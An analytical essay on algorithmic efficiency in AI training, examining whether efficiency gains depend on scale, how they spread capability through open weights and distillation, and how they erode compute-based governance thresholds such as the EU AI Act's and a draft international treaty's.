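Sanderson and colleagues regard this as support for their classification, but it is weak support. The "independent" gains roughly halve in a model about twice the size, when a scale-independent gain should stay about the same. The "dependent" methods go from harmful to roughly neutral, but the experiment was too small to show whether they would help at larger scales. Multi-query attention was also a strange choice, since its purpose is to make a finished model cheaper to run. In the tests that introduced it, one stage of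 text generation ran about twelve times faster, but training efficiency barely changed.

Better evidence comes from mixture-of-experts, a design that splits part of the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each word. Gundlach's team treats it as a constant 2× gain, the largest of the gains they count as independent of scale. Forethought cites two studies with much higher estimates, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are inconsistent, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

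A reader commenting on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about the MIT paper, suggests why earlier comparisons gave low estimates. The reader interprets another study as showing a gain of about 3× when an eighth of the experts are active and 6× when one in thirty-two are, but only if the model also gets three or six times as much data, respectively, for each active parameter. A comparison that trains both designs on the same amount of data would therefore miss much of the benefit. The revised MIT paper accepts that newer ways of scaling up the number of experts might be scale-dependent, but notes that they fall outside the period it covers. If they are, the main gain it lists as scale-independent would count as scale-dependent too.

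Some efficiency gains instead shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering which finds that removing poor text helps when compute is scarce but eventually does harm as compute increases, so a developer with enough compute should not filter at all. This is one paper, and filtering is only one of many ways to improve data. Still, better data may account for a large share of recent progress, and there is no reason to assume that all data improvements favour the largest developers.

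The most important open case is reinforcement learning on reasoning. In the usual version, a model writes out its reasoning on a problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Forethought thinks the gain from this probably depends on scale. A model has to succeed some of the time before there is anything to reinforce, and small models trained this way seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Both points are plausible, but nobody has published a curve showing how the gain changes with compute.

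Producing such a curve would be difficult. Reinforcement learning comes at the end of a long training process, so its results depend on the earlier data and training. Its main benefit may also be teaching models to handle unfamiliar tasks, an ability that has no agreed measure. I lean towards Forethought's view, but without much confidence. The question is important because so much recent progress has come from this kind of training.

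### Finding a method and benefiting from it

An efficiency gain can grow with compute without requiring a large developer to discover it. Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, conflates these two kinds of dependence on compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent methods and says that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

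A critic replying to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the forum copy of that article, says this is false. The Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below the frontier training runs of 2025. Discovery depends on whether researchers can predict from small experiments that something will work at scale. They often can, as when OpenAI predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller.

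The critic seems right about these three cases. A Transformer was already several times better than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and researchers don't need a giant cluster to notice that. But in reply to a similar objection, Josephson reasonably argues that the experiments large companies now call small would have been enormous a few years ago. It is also easy to discard a method too early if it hurts performance at small scale, as sparse attention did in the experiments above.

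Larger compute can help people find methods even when finding them doesn't strictly require it. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. At current scales, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would surely notice. More compute also allows more experiments. The critic accepts this point, and guesses that cutting the available compute to a fifth, with the same researchers, would roughly halve the rate of algorithmic progress. Because it relies on an assumed formula, this estimate is evidence only that the effect could be large.

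More chips can therefore raise measured efficiency by increasing the gains from methods developers already use and by helping developers find new ones.

### Why efficiency can raise spending on compute

Efficiency gains also affect how much developers spend on compute. An essay from Epoch AI argues that they are more likely to raise this spending than lower it. Many commentators expected the opposite when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply trained V3 and R1 models. They thought demand for chips would fall because developers could now do more with less compute.

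Better algorithms work like a fall in the price of AI. Whether people then spend more or less on it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from other goods to AI as AI gets relatively cheaper. In the standard model with a constant elasticity σ, spending on AI relative to everything else is proportional to *p*<sup>1−σ</sup>, where *p* is its relative price. A fall in price therefore raises relative spending only if σ is above one. If the price falls tenfold, relative spending roughly triples when σ is 1.5 and falls to about a third when σ is 0.5.

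The essay gives two reasons for thinking it is above one. A better method raises the performance a developer can expect from a very large training run, making the run more worth paying for. Cheaper AI services also let businesses replace other things they buy, especially human labour, with AI. The second effect could be very large. Wages take about 60% of US national income and computing hardware about 0.6%, so if AI could do every job, spending on compute might grow a hundredfold even without economic growth.

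Computers' share of the American economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 while computing got vastly cheaper, then fell even though computing kept getting cheaper. One explanation is that buyers already had as much computing as they wanted. A second mobile phone, for example, is not much use to someone who already has one. The same could happen with AI if it stays at roughly the level of a good chatbot. Once everybody has one, halving the compute it needs would mostly reduce the amount of compute people buy.

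The argument requires that extra compute keep producing capabilities worth paying for and that AI be able to replace a large amount of labour. The main evidence that these conditions hold is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during years of rapid efficiency gains. This refutes the view that efficiency must reduce spending, but it does not show that efficiency caused the increase. Investors might have spent as much or more with slower algorithmic progress, and the essay does not measure σ. Dario Amodei does describe the mechanism from inside the industry, in remarks that Josephson quotes. He says companies put all their savings from efficiency into training smarter models, as far as their finances allow.

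Distillation fits this pattern less well. It doesn't by itself improve the best model, so it gives the leading developers less reason to build a larger cluster than a method that also works at the frontier would.

### Dividing the credit

This makes it hard to say how much of a surprise comes from efficiency. Suppose Thrift's method gives an efficiency gain of 10× at 10²⁵ FLOP and 40× at 10²⁶. Atlas, which has just built its cluster ten times larger, learns the method and uses it to train a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The old method would have needed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match the result, so effective compute has risen 400-fold since the 10²⁵ FLOP model.

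The cluster alone would have given a 10× gain, and so would the method alone on the old cluster. Multiplied together, these account for 100× of the 400× total. The remaining factor of 4 exists only because Atlas had both. An analyst will credit that factor to whichever is counted second, and so can correctly attribute 40× to either the method or the cluster.

One way to split such a joint gain is a Shapley decomposition, which averages each source's contribution over the possible orders of counting. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study that used it on 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. The study attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale and finds that methods matter more elsewhere. Applied to the logarithm of Atlas's gain, the decomposition would assign 20× to each source. That is a fair way to share credit, but the claim about risk depends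 on how much the efficiency method would help somebody with a small cluster, which the decomposition doesn't measure.

For that purpose, a better question is how large the gain would have been at last year's compute. If Thrift's method gives a 10× gain at any scale, a small developer who learns it gets the full benefit, and this is the kind of efficiency gain the claim describes. A gain that shrinks as compute grows would fit the claim even better. If the method gives Atlas a 40× gain and a university only 2×, most of the surprise depends on Atlas's cluster. Treating it all as an efficiency surprise would then exaggerate how far the capability can spread.

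Outsiders can sometimes answer the question for a published method by testing it at several scales, as the MIT team did. They usually can't answer it for a new closed model such as GPT-5, especially when much of the improvement comes from post-training.

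## Whether efficiency gains spread capability to more developers

Premise 2 of the argument about risk is that efficiency gains spread capability to more developers than gains from larger compute do. Part of this is close to true by definition, since more developers can afford a capability once it takes fewer operations. But most people who want a capable model download someone else's or pay to use it, rather than training their own.

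### The access effect and the performance effect

On a graph of model performance against a developer's investment, the curve rises because more money buys a better model. When methods or chips improve, the whole curve shifts. The horizontal shift is the access effect, which is how much less a fixed level of performance now costs. The vertical shift is how much more performance a fixed budget now buys, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. An improvement that everyone can use produces both effects unless performance has hit a ceiling.

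Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access effect with an image classifier that reaches 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over those four years, chip performance per dollar rose about 4-fold, doubling about every two years, and the compute needed for this accuracy fell about 40-fold, halving every nine months. Together these imply a 160-fold fall in cost, close to the observed 200-fold fall, and better methods account for nearly three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. Pilz and colleagues count both factors as "compute efficiency", but the claim about risk concerns only better methods.

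A hypothetical example involves three groups: large investors who spend heavily to advance the frontier, smaller companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money. At first, nobody can train a model with a given capability. As efficiency improves, the large investors become able to do so, then the smaller companies, and eventually an individual. By then the large investors have used the same improvements to build a considerably better model.

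Large investors tend to discover new capabilities first, even though old ones keep spreading. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the leader's discovery and its wider reproduction a "critical period", which governments could use to prepare. The pattern has exceptions because some specialised models need far less compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. A dangerous capability in such a model need not appear first at a company with a very large cluster.

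The basic model makes three assumptions that Pilz and colleagues know are false: budgets stay constant, everyone gets each improvement, and developers use only models they have trained themselves. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others, and they now publish less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods therefore now reach competitors mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs.

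### A follower with 1% of the budget

Let performance be the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, so each unit is a tenfold increase. Atlas trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and scores 26. A follower with 1% of Atlas's budget can afford 10²⁴ operations and scores 24.

The follower needs a 100-fold efficiency gain to reach 26. This takes 2 years at 10× a year, 4.2 years at 3×, and 2.6 years at the rate of about 6× that Epoch AI derives from its capability index. If cheaper chips add a factor of 1.4 a year, the wait falls to 1.7 years in the fastest case and 3.2 in the slowest.

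By the time the follower reaches 26, Atlas has had the same 100-fold gain and scores 28, so the gap is still 2. If Atlas also keeps raising its spending 3.5-fold a year, the recent rate at the frontier, the gap widens by about half a unit each year, but the follower still reaches 26 on the same date. Premise 2 is about when the follower reaches a given capability, not how far it trails Atlas.

Scale-dependent gains affect both the gap between developers and the follower's progress towards 26. Suppose a new method multiplies Atlas's effective compute by 20 and the follower's by 5. Atlas gains 1.3 units and the follower 0.7, so the gap grows from 2 to 2.6. The follower still moves closer to 26, but only by about half as much as Atlas's results would suggest.

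The same example shows how a surprise from efficiency differs from one that comes from compute. Suppose that a dangerous capability appears at 27, efficiency normally improves tenfold a year, and budgets stay constant. One day Atlas becomes able to train a model at 27 a year earlier than expected. There are several ways this could have happened:

| What happened | Atlas reaches 27 | Follower reaches 27 | Atlas's head start |
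|---|---|---|---|
| No surprise | In 1 year | In 3 years | 2 years |
| Atlas builds a cluster ten times larger | Now | In 3 years | 3 years |
| Both get an extra tenfold efficiency gain | Now | In 2 years | 2 years |
| Atlas gets that gain and keeps it secret | Now | In 3 years | 3 years |

A shared method brings the follower's date forward by a year, while a larger cluster doesn't change it. This is the clearest example of premise 2. But a secret method doesn't change the follower's date either, for as long as it stays secret.

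### Compute at the frontier and efficiency below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of this progress developers share. Theirs is the study of 809 models that attributes 80 to 90% of frontier performance to scale. The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and the test is MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They fit the equation

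ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + *β* log *C* + period + developer + remainder,

where *y* is a model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and *C* is its training compute. The period term captures progress common to all developers. The developer term captures a company's own advantage, its "secret sauce", and the remainder covers whatever is peculiar to the individual model.

Dividing a term by *β* converts it into compute. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the left-hand side, and moving from the first period to the last adds 0.692. Shared progress was therefore equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. The first and last periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so this is a factor of between three and four per year, which agrees with the lower estimates of the efficiency trend. Oddly, there was no further improvement after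 the middle period.

At the frontier, growth in compute has far outweighed efficiency gains. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, scored 85%. GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much training compute. By the fitted equation, that increase alone would have raised the score by more than the actual 55 percentage points.

The 5,000-fold figure for compute growth is shaky. For large closed models, the only source Mertens and colleagues found was a website of unofficial estimates, and their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released some months later, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and calls even that estimate speculative. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, compute grew about 600-fold. The equation also makes GPT-4.5 look unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model, as it would if its compute figure were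 too high. Still, 600 is far more than 7.5, and scale remains the main driver of frontier progress when Mertens and colleagues drop all the unofficial estimates.

Efficiency gains did much more to reduce the compute needed for modest capabilities. Among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, though the paper gives no detailed results for that figure. A comparison of record-holders also depends heavily on one extreme model at each end. Distillation may exaggerate both figures, because Mertens and colleagues leave out the teacher model's compute and treat access to a teacher as part of a company's secret sauce.

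Shared and proprietary methods each contributed a factor of about seven to the 50-fold fall, so a newcomer with only the shared methods would have seen roughly a sevenfold fall. This would still widen access, but much less than the full 50-fold fall would.

The most efficient companies get up to 61 times as much from their compute as small developers do. Microsoft's factor is about 60, while DeepSeek's is 2.3 despite its famously cheap training runs. This gives some reason to doubt the ranking, since a company that prepares its models well for test questions will look efficient on a test. On a mathematics test, the spread between individual models of the same company rises from 41-fold to 186-fold, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers targeted mathematics. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the margins of error are so wide that the main analysis can't establish whether they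 have any company-specific efficiency advantage.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, because its data don't include the compute these models use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues add the ten excluded models, frontier progress depends less on scale, although scale is still the largest factor. Their results are therefore good evidence about the years of ever larger pre-training runs, but weaker evidence about the period since.

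### Whether cheap models catch up with the best

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will eventually make cheap models almost as good as the best. Small developers would then narrow the gap, even though the importance of compute at the frontier might suggest that they will fall further behind.

They compare two developers who each start with $1,000. One keeps spending that amount on each model, and the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year. Both benefit from cheaper chips, at 1.4× a year, and better methods, at 2.8× a year, which together give them 3.9×. Each model's loss falls as a power of effective compute. The difference in loss after *t* years is

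Δ*L* = *A*(3.9<sup>*t*</sup> *C*₀)<sup>−α</sup> − *A*(3.9<sup>*t*</sup> × 3.6<sup>*t*</sup> *C*₀)<sup>−α</sup>,

where *C*₀ is the initial compute, about 10²⁰ FLOP, and *A* and α are constants taken from earlier scaling experiments (1,070 and 0.155).

The gap in loss starts at zero, grows as the second developer pulls ahead, and then shrinks because both losses approach the same floor. With these numbers, it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it falls to about 0.09, even though the second developer then spends about $340 million on a training run and the first still spends $1,000. Under an older scaling rule with a smaller exponent, the gap doesn't peak until about year ten.

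Gundlach and colleagues argue that gaps in benchmark scores shrink as gaps in loss do, because a score can't exceed 100% and the leader eventually runs out of room to improve. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, shows that whether developers converge in capability depends on how it is measured. The paper proves that two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates will converge on any measure that has an upper limit, provided that extra compute never lowers the score. On a measure that has no upper limit and grows reasonably regularly, they converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log *C*), where *C* is compute.

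The logarithm of effective compute, the scale used in the Atlas example, fails that test. The two developers who began with $1,000 are 5.5 units apart on this scale after ten years, and the gap is still growing. The models are the same on either scale, but the loss scale compresses improvements that the logarithmic scale counts in full.

Time horizons are another measure without an obvious limit. If they grow as compute to the power 0.45, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, Atlas, with a hundred times its follower's compute, can complete tasks about eight times as long. When Atlas can do eight-hour tasks, the follower can do one-hour tasks. By the time shared progress has brought the follower to eight hours, Atlas is at sixty-four. Employers can then use either model for eight-hour tasks, but they still need Atlas for the longest projects.

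Fogelson and colleagues apply this to dangerous capabilities. Some harms may depend mainly on crossing a fixed threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through the important steps of making a weapon. If shared progress continues, cheap models will eventually cross such a threshold regardless of what leading developers do. Other harms depend on how many targets an attacker can hit or how well the attacker adapts to defenders, and a lead in compute may remain valuable for these.

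The fixed threshold is the relevant case for premise 2, so the access effect doesn't require the two developers to converge. In the earlier example, the follower reached 26 without closing any of the gap. *Meek Models* is more useful as a reply to the idea that larger compute gives the leaders a permanent advantage, but that reply rests on some strong assumptions, including that the leaders learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure what happens when models learn by reinforcement or from data they generate, because such models may acquire skills that aren't in the text.

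Their data support only part of the argument. On MMLU-Pro, the best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) have come much closer to the best models overall. For training compute, they had to use the number of parameters as a rough stand-in. They call that evidence inconclusive, and the gap looks constant or growing.

### Training, downloading and running

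A developer that lacks a capability can gain it by training its own model, downloading an open-weight one, or running a model that used to be too expensive.

Of these, training is the closest to what premise 2 describes, and efficiency has helped with it. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. It scores 4 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out nine months earlier and used about eight times as much training compute, though the margins of error overlap.

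But a training run of 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations would still cost $42 million at the 10¹⁷ operations per dollar that Gundlach and colleagues take from 2021 hardware, and perhaps a quarter of that on newer chips. Failed runs, experiments and salaries would add to the total. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data come from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Efficiency gains have let companies with tens of millions of dollars train models that used to require much more, but university departments still can't afford to.

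Far more people can download a model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch found the latest date on which the best open-weight model then available would still have matched the frontier. It counted a model as matching if it beat the old leader in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores, which is a generous standard. If the open-weight model's central score must be higher than the old leader's, the lag rises to six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

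*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If the same held for Epoch's figure of four months, the lag would be nearly eight. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use outside hosting services that may serve a degraded version of an open model.

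Cyberattack skills are a more direct test of dangerous capability. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published test results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of GLM-5.3 at six to seven months, but it used different tests, so its estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

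A model that lags by only a few months can also be much less capable. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict when open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but that it was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later became the leading open-weight model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that this model too was far behind the American frontier in a joint test by AISI and CAISI.

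The largest open models need a server to run, but smaller ones fit on a gaming computer. According to a copy of an Epoch AI analysis on the Longterm Wiki, the best models that run on one graphics card costing under $2,500 are about 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Small models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer.

| Open-weight models compared on | Lag behind the closed frontier | Estimate from |
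|---|---|---|
| Epoch's Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| General benchmarks, one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI, copied by the Longterm Wiki |

The third route is running a model, often on someone else's computers. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The difference in units matters for reasoning models, which may be cheap per token but write many tokens.

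The savings varied widely in AISI's tests. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the comparable closed model cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and its closed counterpart cost $12.50. These figures use advertised prices, so they reflect profit margins as well as efficiency.

Cutting the cost of running models can close a capability gap faster than cutting the cost of training them. In the scaling rule that Gundlach and colleagues use, a tenfold cut in the cost of running a model lets a user with a fixed budget run one ten times larger, which would normally take 100 times as much compute to train. The benefit stops once the user can afford the best model on the market. Lower running costs also don't make the user a developer. A company that sells access to a model can monitor its customers and cut them off, but nobody can do this to someone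 who has downloaded the model.

### Efficiency and the decision to release weights

None of these studies measures how much of the spread comes from efficiency and how much from companies choosing to publish their weights. The two work together, so any split would be somewhat arbitrary, but one can still ask what would happen if either were missing.

Without the efficiency gains since GPT-4, a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's would have produced a model worse than GPT-4, and publishing it would have changed little. If DeepSeek had not published V3.2, people could still have paid to use a strong model, but only the few companies able to train something similar would have had their own copy. Efficiency was the main factor in when a company of DeepSeek's size could build the model, and publication then let anyone with enough hardware have a copy.

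The data behind the "secret sauce" study support the same conclusion. Mertens and colleagues often had to trace the training data for models on the study's main leaderboard back to an underlying base model, and 770 of the models derive from 211 base models. Many developers on such a leaderboard have therefore adapted a model that somebody else paid to train, so their presence is not evidence that efficiency gains let more developers train capable models.

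Capability can also spread without efficiency gains. If Atlas spent ten times as much on its next model and then posted the weights online, the new capability would spread that day, even if Atlas's methods hadn't improved. Thieves who stole the weights could also spread it. Most people would struggle to run such a large model, but efficiency gains can fit a similar capability into a model that a gaming computer can run.

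Companies can also change their minds about publishing weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but offered Muse Spark, in April 2026, only through an online service. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but not Qwen3-Max. If the leading open-weight developers all started withholding the weights of their new models, Epoch's four-month lag would start to grow, even if efficiency kept improving at the same rate. Forecasters who had attributed the short lag to efficiency alone would not expect that growth.

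Distillation also lets followers benefit from a leader's larger cluster without receiving the leader's model weights. In the DistilBERT example, the student needed 3% of the teacher's compute. If that ratio held for frontier models, the follower with 1% of Atlas's budget would need only about three times that budget to copy Atlas's latest model, whether Atlas had built it with a new method or with more chips. However, the ratio comes from one small, old model, and copies may be weaker than they look. The Decoder's report on Kimi K3 suggests distillation as a possible reason for the model's poor results on hard cyberattacks.

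So in the first months after a surprise, its source may make little difference to how far the capability spreads. The spread depends more on whether the leader publishes its weights and how easily others can learn from its outputs. The difference that premise 2 describes appears over the following years, as other developers learn or rediscover the method and train their own models. It will be largest for methods that work well on small clusters and are hard to keep secret. OpenAI has not published the method behind GPT-5, and it may work best with a great deal of compute. Even if the access effect is real for a method like that, it could take years to reach anyone with 1% of OpenAI's budget.

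## What efficiency gains do to rules based on compute

A rule based on compute can begin to fail as soon as one developer trains a dangerous model with fewer operations than lawmakers expected it to need, which may happen long before the new method reaches small developers. This is premise 3 of the argument about risk. The arithmetic behind it is simple, but the added danger is harder to judge because it depends on what lawmakers want from the rules and how they respond when the rules weaken.

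### Why governments count operations

Ideally a government would limit what models can do rather than how many operations go into them, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) agree in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty counts operations because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The treaty would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and one, Peter Barnett, also wrote *The Closing Window*.

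An outsider who knows how many chips a developer has can easily calculate an upper limit on the operations it can perform. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format. Atlas's training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 10,000 of these chips busy for almost four months at full speed, and longer in practice. An inspector who knows that Thrift owns 1,000 of them can work out that Thrift would need more than three years for the same run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the formal version of this "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check it, perhaps by re-running some of the jobs. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

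The chips also come from very few places. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, according to Scher and colleagues, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most of them. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory the chips need. China's growing domestic supply chain is an exception. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to find.

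None of this helps an inspector find a better training method.

### The thresholds in law

Existing laws are much milder than the draft treaty. The EU and California rules attach duties to large models but don't ban large training runs. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to define general-purpose systems "with systemic risk", which face additional requirements. A Biden administration executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's AI safety law combines compute and revenue thresholds to decide which firms must meet its transparency requirements. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, April 2026).

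Because of efficiency gains, some capable models already fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Judged on operations alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 is below the threshold, even though it is newer and better than GPT-4, which is above it.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers want to monitor whoever is in the lead, a fixed compute threshold can keep working for years, because the biggest spenders usually use better methods to build better models and keep their training runs large, though GPT-5 was an exception. The threshold is less reliable if lawmakers are worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, because the compute needed for that ability keeps falling towards the threshold.

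### Two ways for a threshold to fail

*The Closing Window* deals with the more demanding case, in which governments one day conclude that further AI development is too dangerous. Barnett asks whether they could still restrain it. He has in mind the system in the draft treaty, under which governments would ban training above a threshold, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would undermine the threshold.

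A compute threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters to train and models below the threshold are harmless. Efficiency gains first make some models below the threshold dangerous, and governments can respond by lowering it. Lowering it no longer helps once a dangerous model can be trained on a cluster too small for anyone to be monitoring.

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, under optimistic assumptions. Two years is long enough to make a prohibited run on an unmonitored cluster somewhat impractical.

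If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, a cluster that now needs two years for a training run could match the result in eight months with next year's methods, and in less than three months with those of the year after. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but these are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. In Barnett's example, governance through compute becomes infeasible when somebody can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

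He lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' option of restraint and rates how reversible each one is. He rates states' refusal to accept inspections as reversible and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. Continued algorithmic progress gets the worst rating, "almost impossible". These are one researcher's judgements, but the last is hard to dispute, because a government cannot make the world's researchers forget a method the way it can dismantle a data centre.

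The creation of a dangerous model gets the same rating. A finished model is easy to copy, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines, so nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that all of them are gone. This affects the comparison between Atlas and Thrift, because a much larger cluster leaves the threshold intact, but its owner may use it to train the dangerous model before any government has agreed to a threshold. Governments would then also have to control the model's use, which Barnett considers far harder than controlling training.

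### How long a margin lasts

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations today and that governments ban runs above 10²⁴. The margin is a factor of 1,000. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the model needs 10²⁷/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> operations after *t* years, and it reaches the line when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = 1,000. So the margin lasts

*t* = ln(1,000)/ln(*g*) years.

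| Gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Byrnes's rough upper figure for learning algorithms alone | 26 years |
| 1.9× | Forethought's reading of the MIT results, with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 11 years |
| 3× | The 2024 study, which the draft treaty relies on | 6.3 years |
| 10× | Ho's personal estimate of 2026 | 3 years |
| 60× | Scher's weighted average for catch-up, rounded up | 1.7 years |

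Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites a range of 3× to 60×, so on those figures the margin lasts between twenty months and just over six years. A treaty that took several years to negotiate could use up much of that time before it came into force.

The five rows are estimates of different quantities. Byrnes's 1.3× leaves out better data. The 60× is a catch-up rate, which is the right kind to use if the dangerous model already exists. Scher's median of 16× is probably a safer choice than the average, though, and it gives two and a half years. If the ban has worked and nobody has trained such a model, the slower rates for progress at the frontier are more appropriate. Ho and colleagues' main estimate of 6× gives just under four years.

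Nobody knows how much compute the dangerous model needs at the start, either. If it needs 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁷, the margin is a factor of 100 instead of 1,000 and lasts two thirds as long at any of these rates. Scher and colleagues give this uncertainty as a reason to set the threshold low. Their threshold of 10²⁴ operations is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025.

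An unexpected tenfold efficiency gain like Thrift's immediately cuts the thousandfold margin to a hundredfold. If efficiency otherwise improves 3× a year, a rule that governments had expected to hold for 6.3 years will now hold for 4.2. Atlas's tenfold larger cluster leaves the margin unchanged, because a dangerous model still takes as many operations as before. Premise 3 is therefore correct as long as a threshold is holding somebody back.

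Average rates of progress also understate the risk from sudden gains. The 2024 study estimated that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues point out that steady progress would give plenty of warning that the treaty was becoming unstable, while a jump of this kind might give very little.

### Lowering the line and regulating companies

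The obvious response is to lower the threshold as methods improve. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after three years to keep pace. At 10× a year, it would have to fall to 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in a week.

Lowering a compute threshold brings many more developers under the rules. Much of the appeal of these thresholds is that they cover only a few potentially dangerous systems and exempt everyone else, and each reduction makes this less true. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

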